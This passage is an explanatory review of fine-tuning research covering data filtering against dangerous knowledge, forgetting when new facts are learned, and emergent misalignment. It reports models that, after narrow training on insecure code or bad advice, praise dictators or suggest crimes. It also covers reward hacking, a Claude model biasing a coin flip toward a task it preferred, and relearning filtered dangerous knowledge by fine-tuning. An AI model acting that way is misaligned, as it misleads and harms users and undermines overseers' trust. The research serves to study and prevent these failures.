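| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | DETER | DETER compared with filtering alone |
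|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million | 3.05 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million | 4.07 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million | 13.53 times |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million | 20.36 times |

Gradient ascent did little general harm here, although it often ruins a finished model. Glarou and Jaggi suggest the harm may have been small because ordinary pretraining keeps supporting useful predictions between the suppression steps. At the largest size, loss on general text rose by only 0.01 compared with the unfiltered model. But loss on questions about biology, the subject closest to medicine, rose by 0.59, compared with 0.44 for filtering alone.

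The increase with model size is encouraging, but the absolute amounts are tiny. Even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data, and the protection from filtering alone lasted for 100,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 300 million tokens in the biology experiments, because the two studies measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by picking up their style and vocabulary, which probably takes far less text than learning the specific facts that O'Brien and colleagues asked about.

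On medical questions, filtering individual tokens had also caught up with DETER by the end of the longest fine-tuning runs. Glarou and Jaggi haven't yet tested the two methods together.

### Where filtering falls short

A filtered model can still use information that someone puts in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions, and the filtered models did well on them when given a passage containing each answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with a passage in the prompt.

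How much this matters depends on where the information comes from. If a model can find a dangerous procedure with a web search, so can the user, and the model adds less. A company that hosts its own model could even use this limit by giving a filtered model access to a restricted database only when serving trusted users.

Someone with the weights can also teach the model the knowledge again. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run several thousand. They expect good training data to be harder to get. The benchmark and documents they used, which cover harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge in several fields, cost more than $200,000 to create.

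The researchers also tried to strengthen filtering by adding machine-written documents full of false biology, much as in synthetic document fine-tuning, but this often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous-knowledge questions. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better on the tests, and that the false claims were too inconsistent to give the models false beliefs.

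Developers also have to decide what to filter before pretraining begins, so if they discover a new danger in a finished model, they have to retrain, distil or fall back on suppression. The filter has to remove enough related text to keep the model from learning the subject, without also removing useful science. A more capable model might still work out some of the missing facts from the remaining text. Experiments on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer can't rule this out.

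Filtering training data is better at keeping precise facts out of a model than at preventing general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues contrast their results with those of studies that filtered out toxic and other harmful text, which sometimes made models easier to provoke into bad behaviour. They suggest that a model needs specific documents to learn a laboratory technique, but can be rude or try to comply with a harmful request without precise knowledge. Seeing examples of bad behaviour may also help a model learn to avoid it.

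General skills are difficult to filter out for a different reason. Lee and colleagues could separate Korean from English because almost every document is clearly in one language or the other. But planning an attack on a computer network draws on programming, writing and reasoning, which a model learns from nearly all of its training data. A developer can filter out descriptions of particular attacks, but a model that is good at software will still have most of the skills needed to devise one.

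## How learning new facts and tasks damages old ones

Adding new facts to a model through fine-tuning can unintentionally damage what it already knows. After training on several thousand unfamiliar facts, a model may get questions wrong that it used to answer correctly, even when the new facts don't contradict the old ones. Researchers call severe losses of this kind catastrophic forgetting. Fine-tuning that makes a model forget facts can also make it hallucinate, which means making false statements.

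### How one fact can overwrite another

The same weights hold many facts, so a change that stores one fact can disturb others. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, explain this with a simple model of memory. Each subject, such as Milan, has a key, which is the list of numbers that represents it inside the network. A matrix of weights turns the key into a score for each possible answer. If training changes the score of answer $y$ by $c_y$ for a new subject $j$, it also changes that answer's score for an old subject $h$:

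$$\Delta s_y(h) = c_y \,(k_j \cdot k_h)$$

The last factor is the overlap between the two keys, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common.

Suppose a model is asked which country Milan is in, and it gives Italy a score of 2 and Greece a score of 0. It then learns that Bergadena, an invented city, is in Greece. Because the name looks Italian, training has to lower Italy's score for Bergadena by 1 as well as raise Greece's by 1. If the keys for Bergadena and Milan overlap by 0.8, Italy's score for Milan falls to 1.2 and Greece's rises to 0.8.

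| New facts learned | Italy's score for Milan | Greece's score for Milan | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.0 | Italy |
| One Greek city, overlap 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 | Italy |
| Two Greek cities, overlap 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.6 | Greece |
| Two places in Greece with random codes for names, overlap 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.2 | Italy |

In practice, the new facts would name many different countries, and their effects on Milan would partly cancel. They would still add up over time, much as a random walk drifts away from its starting point. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that the chance of forgetting a fact rises as this quantity falls:

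$$\frac{m}{\eta\sqrt{S/d}}$$

Here $m$ is the right answer's lead over the next-best answer, $\eta$ is the step size, $d$ is the length of the keys, and $S$ is the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old fact. The formula predicts that large steps and many similar new facts will do the most damage, and that old facts with a small $m$ will be lost first.

### Known, unknown and held-out facts

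Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts makes a model get familiar ones wrong. Kaplan and colleagues rebuilt that experiment, mainly with a Qwen 2.5 model of 1.5 billion parameters. The questions covered simple facts, such as which country a place is in or what language a book is in. The researchers tried each question with 20 prompts and counted a fact as known if the model always answered correctly, and as unknown if it never did. They trained the model on 8,000 facts of each kind and held out other known facts. A fall in accuracy on the held-out facts would mean that the model had lost knowledge it had before this training.

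In the first one or two epochs, the model learned how to answer this kind of question, and its accuracy on held-out facts peaked at 93%. It then began to learn the unknown facts, and held-out accuracy fell by about 15 points. Held-out accuracy stayed at about 96% when the model trained on known facts alone, so learning the question format didn't cause the drop.

Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, ended 11 to 12 points lower than when they were trained only on known facts. All three models lost more accuracy on facts they had known only partly. The smallest model's accuracy on those facts fell by about 21 points, which fits the prediction that a correct answer is easier to displace when it is only slightly more probable than the alternatives.

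### Training only some of the weights

Language models alternate between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Earlier research had linked feed-forward layers to storing facts, so Kaplan and colleagues trained one kind of layer at a time and froze the rest.

| Weights trained | Unknown facts learned | Accuracy on known facts | Accuracy on held-out facts |
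|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| All, with known facts only | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers protected old facts, but the model learned almost no new ones. Training smaller pieces of the feed-forward layers gave results in between. With one of these pieces trained, the model learned 24% of the unknown facts and kept held-out accuracy at 88%. Attention layers therefore don't seem to be a safer place to put new facts, since training them alone avoids the damage mostly because the model learns so little. This is still useful to a developer who wants only a new answer format. However, an appendix contradicts the paper's table by stating that training all the attention weights doesn't prevent forgetting and that only training a single attention matrix does.

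### Interference, capacity or a habit of guessing

Learning new facts might cause errors in at least three ways. The new facts might interfere with similar old ones, as in the Milan example. The model might not have enough capacity to store both. Or it might learn to guess, because training rewards it for answering questions whose answers it hasn't learned.

To separate these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model which countries invented places were in. Some places had names like Bergadena, built from pieces of real names, and others had random codes like "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned every new fact in both cases, but accuracy on held-out facts fell by 39 points with a million name-like places and by about 4 with a million random codes.

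The researchers also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with pieces of code. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar each kind was to real cities in the model's internal representations. They then taught the model 10,000 facts about each kind.

| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Loss on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
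| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This is strong evidence for interference, because the amount of new information and the training were the same each time. It is weaker evidence against the other two explanations.

If there are about 200 possible countries, a million random assignments contain roughly 7.6 million bits. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) estimates that modern models can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, which is at least 3 billion bits for a model of this size. The million facts would fill at most about a quarter of one percent of that, so the experiment could hardly have detected a shortage of capacity.

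Limited capacity can cause forgetting, particularly in small models trained for a very long time. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens of text, which used nearly all its capacity. It couldn't get better at Spanish without getting worse at English, even when the training penalised changes to its English. A model that had seen only 20 tokens per parameter improved at Spanish with hardly any loss in English.

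The guessing habit would also be hard to see in the experiment with invented places. The model could answer all the held-out questions, so a greater tendency to guess wouldn't have made its answers wrong. The habit should show up on questions about things the model never knew.

### Training only on what the model already knows

*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) tested models on that kind of question. Its method, Recall Rewrite, removes claims from the training answers if the base model can't recall them. A stronger model splits each answer into separate claims and writes five questions about each factual one. The base model answers every question twice. A claim stays if at least two of the questions get a correct answer and no more than two get a contradictory one. The stronger model then rewrites the answer without the rejected claims, or replaces it with a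 refusal if too little is left.

Qwen3-4B was fine-tuned on about 3,500 conversations and then asked for biographies of 500 people. Evidence supported 36% of its claims after ordinary fine-tuning and 56% after Recall Rewrite. Much of the improvement came from making fewer claims. The model declined to write 252 of the biographies, compared with 4 before, and the total number of supported claims fell by half.

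A further experiment varied only the share of known claims in the training answers, with the same prompts and the same number of refusals.

| Known claims in training | Refusals, out of 500 | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

The jump in refusals is good evidence that training on unfamiliar claims teaches a model to guess. Removing half of these claims had almost no effect, so a developer who wants less guessing may have to filter quite thoroughly, and accept a model that sometimes refuses questions it could have answered.

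### Holding the old answers in place

Developers often do want a model to learn new facts. Kaplan and colleagues reduced the damage with self-distillation, in which an earlier copy of the model acts as a teacher. They trained the model on known facts for one epoch, so that it learned the question format, and saved a frozen copy. They then trained on known and unknown facts together, with a penalty for moving away from the copy's probabilities:

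$$L = L_{\text{facts}} + \lambda \sum_y p_0(y) \log \frac{p_0(y)}{p(y)}$$

Here $p_0(y)$ is the copy's probability for token $y$, $p(y)$ is the current model's, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they become more different.

With this penalty, the model still learned 93.4% of the unknown facts, and accuracy on held-out facts ended only about 2 points below its peak. Penalising changes to the weights instead worked much less well, leaving held-out accuracy between 78% and 84%. A weight penalty limits every change equally, whether or not the change affects an answer.

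The penalty also worked when it covered only the copy's 76 most probable tokens at each position, but not when it covered 76 random ones. It seems to work by preserving the relative probabilities of plausible answers. Ordinary training on name-like places shifted the model's representations of held-out places by about 11%. Self-distillation limited the shift to about 5%, the same as training on random codes.

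Self-distillation helped less on general instruction data. After ordinary training on 15,000 examples, accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below the best level seen in any run, compared with 1.7 points below with self-distillation. But ordinary training had first raised accuracy, and the final score was only 2.6 points below its starting level, a difference of about six of the 229 test questions.

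Marek and colleagues apply a similar penalty to text that the model wrote before fine-tuning, so they don't need the original pretraining data. When they gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that begins a document, it produced text much like pretraining data. When they taught it Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, the penalty prevented nearly all of the drop in its scores on general knowledge tests. The penalty also let their smaller models learn quickly with large steps, without the forgetting these usually cause.

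### When 240 examples beat 1,920

Fine-tuning on more data can make a model worse at answering factual questions. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained five Llama models to answer such questions and found that scores peaked at 240 examples. When trained only on facts it had never got right, Llama-3-8B scored 8.9 points lower with 1,920 examples than with 240. The paper's headline figure of 14 points compares different kinds of training data. With 1,920 examples of facts it could already partly recall, the model scored 12 points higher than with the same number of unfamiliar ones.

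The researchers then sorted the weights by how much training had changed them and returned the most changed ones to their original values.

| Share of weights restored | Score after 1,920 unfamiliar facts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 45.0% |
| 5% | 49.9% |
| 20% | 54.8% |
| 40% | 55.4% |
| 60% | 1.5% |

Restoring 20% of the weights to their original values reversed more than 90% of the total change, and the score recovered to roughly its level after training on 240 examples. Most of what training did to this model was therefore unnecessary or harmful. The restored weights came from the original model and could have brought the lost facts back, so the recovery doesn't show that the fine-tuned model still held them. Restoring too many weights also ruined the model. The safe amount varied with the training data, and for some datasets 40% was far too much.

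### Smaller steps

The formula for forgetting includes the step size, so the simplest remedy to try is a smaller step. In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that smaller steps teach a specialist subject about as well as larger ones and greatly reduce the damage to general abilities, though they don't always eliminate it. Giving some tokens less weight in the training loss helped further, but no method the researchers tried avoided the trade-off altogether.

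How much a model forgets can depend heavily on the training settings. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) taught Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools, once with large steps and once with smaller steps and fewer examples per step. The model trained with the gentler settings scored 1 point lower on the new task but 9 points higher on older abilities, so a developer who compared only new-task scores would have picked the model that had forgotten more.

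Neither the training loss nor the movement of the weights showed which runs damaged old abilities, so developers have to test those abilities directly. Testing a few of them may be enough. In these experiments, testing only general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests led to the same settings as testing all nine abilities.

Smaller training steps can also do more damage than larger ones. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports training Qwen3-14B-Base on reasoning examples for one epoch. The model's instruction-following score fell from 64% to 54% with the larger step size, and to 41% with a step size five times smaller. The model also learned less competition mathematics with the smaller steps. Perhaps it had only partly learned the new style of answering, although a second epoch improved its mathematics and barely improved its instruction following.

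### Why reinforcement learning may forget less

A question usually has many acceptable answers, and the model is already much more likely to write some than others. Suppose a model gives a correct answer in a familiar wording 50% of the time, a correct answer in an unusual wording 0.1% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. RL mostly reinforces the familiar wording, because the model produces it far more often than the unusual one. SFT reinforces whichever wording the examples use. The KL divergence from the new model to the old is about 0.7 if training only removes the wrong answers, and 6.9 if it makes the unusual wording certain.

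In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that this difference explains why RL causes less forgetting. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for each method. At the same level of success on the new task, the RL models kept much more of their older abilities.

Further experiments tested which feature of RL reduced forgetting. A model trained with an RL method that used only its own correct answers, and never penalised wrong ones, forgot as little as a model trained with GRPO. A model trained with a method that penalised another model's wrong answers forgot about as much as one trained with SFT. The reduction therefore came from training on the model's own answers, not from penalising wrong ones.

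The clearest test used a small image network trained to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even digit. The correct labels closest to what the network already tended to output could be calculated, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. So SFT can preserve old abilities very well if its examples are close to what the model would already produce, though such examples are much harder to find for a real task.

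In the image network, KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, far more than changes in weights or activations. In the language models, it explained 71%. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds that RL causes less forgetting, as does SFT on answers produced by RL. But its correlation between KL divergence and forgetting is only 0.52, so KL divergence is probably only part of the explanation.

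Joshi and colleagues question how large RL's advantage is. In one comparison from that earlier work, they found SFT settings that matched GRPO on the new task with essentially no loss elsewhere. They also compared SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), in which the model writes its own answer with guidance from a copy of itself that can see the example answer. They chose each method's settings based on both how much the model gained and how much it forgot.

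| New task, Qwen2.5-7B | SFT: gain, loss elsewhere | SDFT: gain, loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 34.6, 1.4 points | 37.0, 3.2 points |
| Tool use | 28.5, 2.7 points | 28.5, 2.1 points |
| Law | 23.3, 9.9 points | 26.7, 5.4 points |

SFT was competitive with SDFT on science and tool use but clearly worse on law. SDFT also worked well across a wider range of step sizes. Training on a model's own answers therefore looks like a safer default, though SFT can come close on some tasks with well-chosen settings.

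Released models show less of a difference between RL and SFT. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) compared nearly 30 models before and after further training, question by question. They corrected for luck, since two models that guess at random on yes-or-no questions would appear to forget 25% of them. RL and SFT on reasoning behaved similarly. Forgetting was mostly below 20%, with more on questions about culture and general knowledge, and larger models usually forgot less. Because these models came from different developers with different data, the comparison is weaker evidence about the two methods than a controlled experiment, though a better guide to what to expect in practice.

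### How much of the loss is really suppression?

Some apparent forgetting is only a change in how the model answers. Harmon and colleagues found that some programming models answered ordinary questions with code, which sometimes contained the right answer. Others did not answer multiple-choice questions with the letter of an option. Putting a few example questions in the prompt reduced the problem in some models, so the training had suppressed those answers without erasing them.

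Joshi and colleagues also found losses mostly on tasks where the model had to write something, such as code, mathematics or a refusal. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense stayed fairly stable. This pattern could mean that the model kept much of its knowledge but became worse at producing it. It could also result from real damage, because the two groups of tests cover different abilities, and writing a working program takes more than recognising a right answer.

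Fast recovery would be better evidence that the old knowledge survived. Jain and colleagues trained small models to count a new letter, and the models usually regained the ability to count the old one after brief retraining. But these models had learned simple procedures, which may survive more easily than thousands of separate facts.

Interference between facts is harder to classify. In the Milan example, the original link to Italy is still part of the sum, and subtracting the new additions would restore it exactly, but someone who has only the final weights can't tell which part to subtract. Kaplan and colleagues accept that interference may disrupt a model's recall of a fact without erasing the fact.

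Deeb and Roger's test for unlearning could help here too. If retraining on some of the lost facts also brought back the others, the developer wouldn't have to reteach each one.

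## How narrow training shifts a model's whole character

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow task can change how it behaves on unrelated questions. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model began praising dictators and recommending crimes in reply to ordinary questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

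Most of the model's answers were still normal. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions Betley and colleagues had selected, and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. A second model graded every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, at least 50 for coherence.

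As a control, Betley and colleagues trained another copy of the model on the same kind of flawed code, but with requests that presented it as material for a security course. This largely removed the broad misalignment, so learning to write flawed code wasn't enough to cause it. The two sets of requests differed in what they implied about the motives of whoever wrote the answers.

Training on wrong advice can have the same effect as training on insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) showed this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by training GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank or starting a Ponzi scheme. Correct advice on the same subjects had no such effect. Wrong advice also misaligned a version of GPT-4o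 that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, so the cause can't simply be that fine-tuning weakens safety training.

Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning, by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. A reward carries far less information than a written example, so it could hardly teach a detailed new character. They suggest that the training drew on something the model already represented. The written reasoning of some of these models included references to playing a different character, such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy".

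### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer a general explanation that they credit largely to earlier writers. A network has to learn to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters to predict their text, so it learns many personas during pretraining. Post-training then elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, someone who chats with Claude is mostly interacting with a character that the network produces.

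Under this model, we can predict a training example's effect by asking what sort of character would respond to the request as the example does. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character.

A simplified calculation shows how this could turn bad code into bad character. Suppose the network allows for two possible authors, a careful engineer with probability 99% and a saboteur with probability 1%. The engineer would give a flawed answer to 1% of requests and the saboteur to 50%. Each flawed answer then multiplies the odds of the saboteur by 50, so after $n$ of them the odds are

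$$\frac{P(\text{saboteur})}{P(\text{engineer})} = \frac{1}{99} \times 50^n$$

The saboteur's probability rises from 1% to 34% after one flawed answer and to 96% after two. But if the user asks for flawed code to show a class, both authors would supply it, so the saboteur's probability stays at 1%. Marks and colleagues think fine-tuning probably involves more than this kind of updating, but treating it this way makes the reasoning clear.

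The same reasoning explains why a training prompt that describes cheating as acceptable can remedy reward hacking. Researchers call this inoculation prompting, and it also prevents broad misalignment from training on insecure code if the prompts explicitly ask for such code.

Some of the best evidence comes from experiments unrelated to harm. Researchers trained a model to use old-fashioned names for birds, and it then gave 38 as the number of US states, which was correct in the late nineteenth century. A person who used those bird names might well have given the same answer, even though it doesn't help with naming birds.

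Marks and colleagues also point to behaviour that post-training is unlikely to have rewarded. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about its "secret goal", the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, a common goal of AIs in takeover stories. These examples show that models borrow from human and fictional characters, but they are weaker evidence that a character governs most of what a model does. Any good text predictor might complete a sentence about an AI's secret goal with paperclips.

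Evidence from inside the network is more direct. Lu and colleagues found a direction in models' activations that separates the Assistant from less Assistant-like characters. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people, so post-training apparently built the Assistant partly from something the base model already had. Marks and colleagues warn that this kind of evidence may be biased, because features left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features post-training creates.

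### How much behaviour the character explains

The main question that Marks and colleagues leave open is whether understanding the Assistant would be enough to predict everything an AI assistant does. The network could be like an operating system that runs characters and has no goals itself, or at the other extreme, it could have its own goals and use the Assistant only as a mask. Between these extremes, training might build a simple mechanism for switching between characters, for example to whichever one keeps the user talking. The system would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters cared about it.

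Claude's behaviour outside the chat format gives some evidence against the idea that its assistant character is a mask over a network with strong goals of its own. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat markers, it continued the text as part of a data file, as a base model might. If the network had such goals, we might expect them to show up there too.

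In another experiment, which is harder to explain, the Assistant's preferences affected text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. A user's message described a coin flip that would decide whether the model got a task it liked or one it disliked, and the message broke off just before the result. In one version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the user's sentence with the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and with the other result 1% of the time. Its base model produced the two results nearly equally often across many versions of the test.

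Marks and colleagues don't think these observations settle the question. They expect that much more post-training could make the persona account less complete, although they hadn't noticed it becoming a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

### Finding bad characters inside a model

If fine-tuning brings out an existing character, researchers should be able to find traces of that character in the activations. Wang and colleagues looked for them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary:

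$$h \approx \sum_i a_i d_i$$

Each direction $d_i$ is a feature, and $a_i$ is how active it is. For most features, $a_i$ is zero on any given token. The researchers built their dictionary of 2.1 million features from GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text, then took these steps:

1. Record the features' activity on 44 test prompts before and after training on bad advice.
2. Pick out the 1,000 features whose activity rose most.
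3. Steer the original model towards each one, and misaligned models away from it, to see which features affect misalignment.
4. Read the pretraining text on which the most effective features are most active.

The most effective feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Steering GPT-4o towards it caused misalignment, and steering misaligned models away from it suppressed misalignment. Several other strong features were related to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

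This feature also responded to bad training examples before there were enough of them to cause misaligned answers. In mixtures of good and bad examples, its activity rose when only 5% were bad. Misaligned answers appeared only at higher shares, where 25% was enough for health advice and 75% for code.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice made 17% to 35% of the models' answers misaligned. It amplified features for sarcasm, manipulation and attempts to unlock an "uncensored" AI, and suppressed features for refusal, safety and the identity of an assistant. Steering Gemma 3 27B along one such feature made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with 35% from fine-tuning.

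The researchers also tried steering with random features from among those whose activity had changed most, which is an important check because steering can break a model in many ways. These features almost never produced coherent misaligned answers. But only about a fifth of the features the researchers had picked as promising worked, and features that changed more during fine-tuning didn't necessarily have more effect.

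To see where such features might come from, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the ones that activated the features most. They found villains from fiction, accounts of domination and control, and mocking opinion pieces. The models' pretraining data isn't public, so the search shows only what kind of text could have shaped the features.

Training on these documents, reformatted as answers to prompts, didn't reliably cause misalignment. The highest rate was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. Training on new questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same documents produced misalignment rates of up to about 11%, with little incoherence. Question-answer pairs based on random documents had a smaller effect, so the subject matter also contributed.

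Vetter and colleagues couldn't tell whether the question-and-answer format or the machine-written style mattered more. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that training on human-written answers to chemistry questions from a web forum did cause broad misalignment, which suggests that format may matter more. Those answers were already replies to real questions, whereas the villain stories had to be turned into replies.

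### Blocking and injecting a persona

Features found by comparing a model before and after training might result from misalignment rather than cause it. Nadaf avoided this problem by identifying the relevant directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning.

Nadaf had the model read the same reply twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as careful. Since the reply was the same, the difference in activations reflects the description of the speaker. Nadaf repeated this for many replies in four subjects, including code and sports, and kept the four main directions of difference in each subject, which together span a subspace. The four subspaces overlapped about 650 times as much as random ones would, so the model represents recklessness in similar ways across subjects.

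Blocking a subspace means removing the part of the activations that lies in it. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, the activations become

$$h' = h - UU^\top h$$

Nadaf applied this throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, and in a separate experiment added the persona direction to the model without any fine-tuning.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
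|---|---|---|
| Block in the activations during training | 0.0% | 27.7% with no block, 27.5% with a random subspace blocked |
| Block in the weight updates instead | 26.6% | 26.7% with no block |
| Add to the untrained model, at the strongest dose within the planned range | 45.4% | 0% with nothing added, and none with a random direction |

The first and last rows are good evidence that the misalignment works through a representation the model already had. The last row is particularly striking because it involved no harmful training. Blocking the subspace only once training was finished removed about a third of the misalignment, so a trained model may have other ways to express it.

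The successful block also stopped the model from giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, and its score on that narrow task fell from 0.902 to 0. Nadaf measured narrow and broad behaviour on the same alignment scale, so some of this drop follows by definition. But the block may also have prevented the model from representing any bad character, including the reckless adviser in the training examples. It is therefore a useful test of the mechanism but would be a poor remedy for a developer who needed to keep the narrow behaviour.

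These results come from one 14-billion-parameter model trained with LoRA. The model had already been instruction-tuned, so the subspace could come from pretraining or from the developer's post-training. The subspace overlaps considerably with the direction that represents the Assistant, although blocking only the part outside that direction worked just as well. Nadaf cites other researchers who found that emergent misalignment mostly fails to appear in open models, but Vetter and colleagues produced it in all four of their open models. How common it is probably depends on the training recipe.

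### Evidence about the speaker, or a side effect of optimisation

Nadaf gives two explanations for why the change is so broad. On the inference account, the training examples are evidence about who is speaking, and the model applies its revised idea of the speaker in every context. On the accumulation account, training changes whatever weights lower the loss, and unrelated behaviour changes as a by-product because it depends on some of the same weights.

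The security-course control and the bird names favour the inference explanation, because what spread in each case was what one would expect of the person the examples implied. The reckless-speaker subspace also fits, since it existed before the harmful training, and broad misalignment didn't form when the subspace was blocked throughout that training.

But the security-course control didn't reduce misalignment in Nadaf's own model. After training on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the security-course version. The first training step did push the model slightly more towards misaligned answers when the code wasn't presented as educational. But that difference was about 7% of the push the two versions shared, and a step on ordinary harmless chat pushed in the same direction at least as strongly. Most of the early movement therefore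 had nothing to do with the speaker's intent, as accumulation would predict.

Another test kept the amount of bad data fixed but spread it over four subjects instead of one. Inference predicts a larger effect, because someone who gives bad advice on several subjects is more likely to be bad in general. Misaligned answers became more probable than the separate effects of the four subjects would suggest. But the result reversed when Nadaf also counted the change in the probability of good answers. The increase in misaligned answers that the model wrote could also have been due to chance. Nadaf counts this experiment in favour of inference, but the support is weak.

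Zhang and colleagues studied the training process in models with up to 32 billion parameters and found that the better a model learned the narrow examples, the more misaligned it usually became. They varied how the step size changed during training, but no variation produced a model that learned the examples as well while staying much better aligned. This pattern fits the view that misalignment is a by-product of optimisation. It also fits the view that the model infers a broader character from the examples, since a model that has learned more from them has also absorbed more evidence for that inference.

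Their chemistry data is a bigger problem for the idea that the model infers a malicious author from its training data. Training on the forum's most unpopular answers caused more misalignment than training on its most popular ones, as expected, but the popular ones caused some too, even though a well-liked chemistry answer is hardly evidence of malice.

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on false but harmless answers to mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports questions, sorted into five levels of wrongness. A mildly wrong trivia answer puts the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and an extremely wrong one has it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. With the mathematics data, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the lowest level to over 60% at the highest. After training, the model gave the wrong answers when it replied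 freely but still favoured the right ones in multiple-choice tests.

Wang and colleagues had found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, which seems to conflict with this. Their scoring may partly explain the difference, because the obviously wrong examples produced more absurd replies, which they counted as incoherent instead of misaligned.

*Knowingly Wrong* also trained models on false versions of single facts about recent events, using two sets of answers. One set came from a model instructed to assert the false version, and the other came from a model given a coherent account of a world in which it was true. The researchers removed the instructions before training. Training on the second set caused less misalignment for 11 of 12 facts and, according to a linear probe, left the model believing the false version more fully.

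Inference explains this fairly well. Someone who confidently states what they know to be false is lying and may be untrustworthy in other ways, whereas an honest mistake is no evidence of that. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues instead attribute the effect to the inconsistency between what the model states and what it represents as true. Their experiments don't separate these explanations, and the two sets of answers also differed in wording, so belief may not be the only cause.

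Wang and colleagues propose a mechanism that combines the two accounts. Training strengthens a bad persona because doing so makes the bad training answers more probable, which lowers the loss. The persona's other habits are strengthened too, because pretraining had already linked them to it. This would explain why the misbehaviour resembles a recognisable character, but not why training on harmless chat or good chemistry answers can also cause drift, which looks more like ordinary damage from fine-tuning.

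### Turning a model back, and starting from a better character

Emergent misalignment can be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on 120 examples of secure code, after which it gave only one doubtful answer in their test. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well, though it had nothing to do with code. So few examples are unlikely to have taught the model good behaviour again. They probably elicited the Assistant that was still there.

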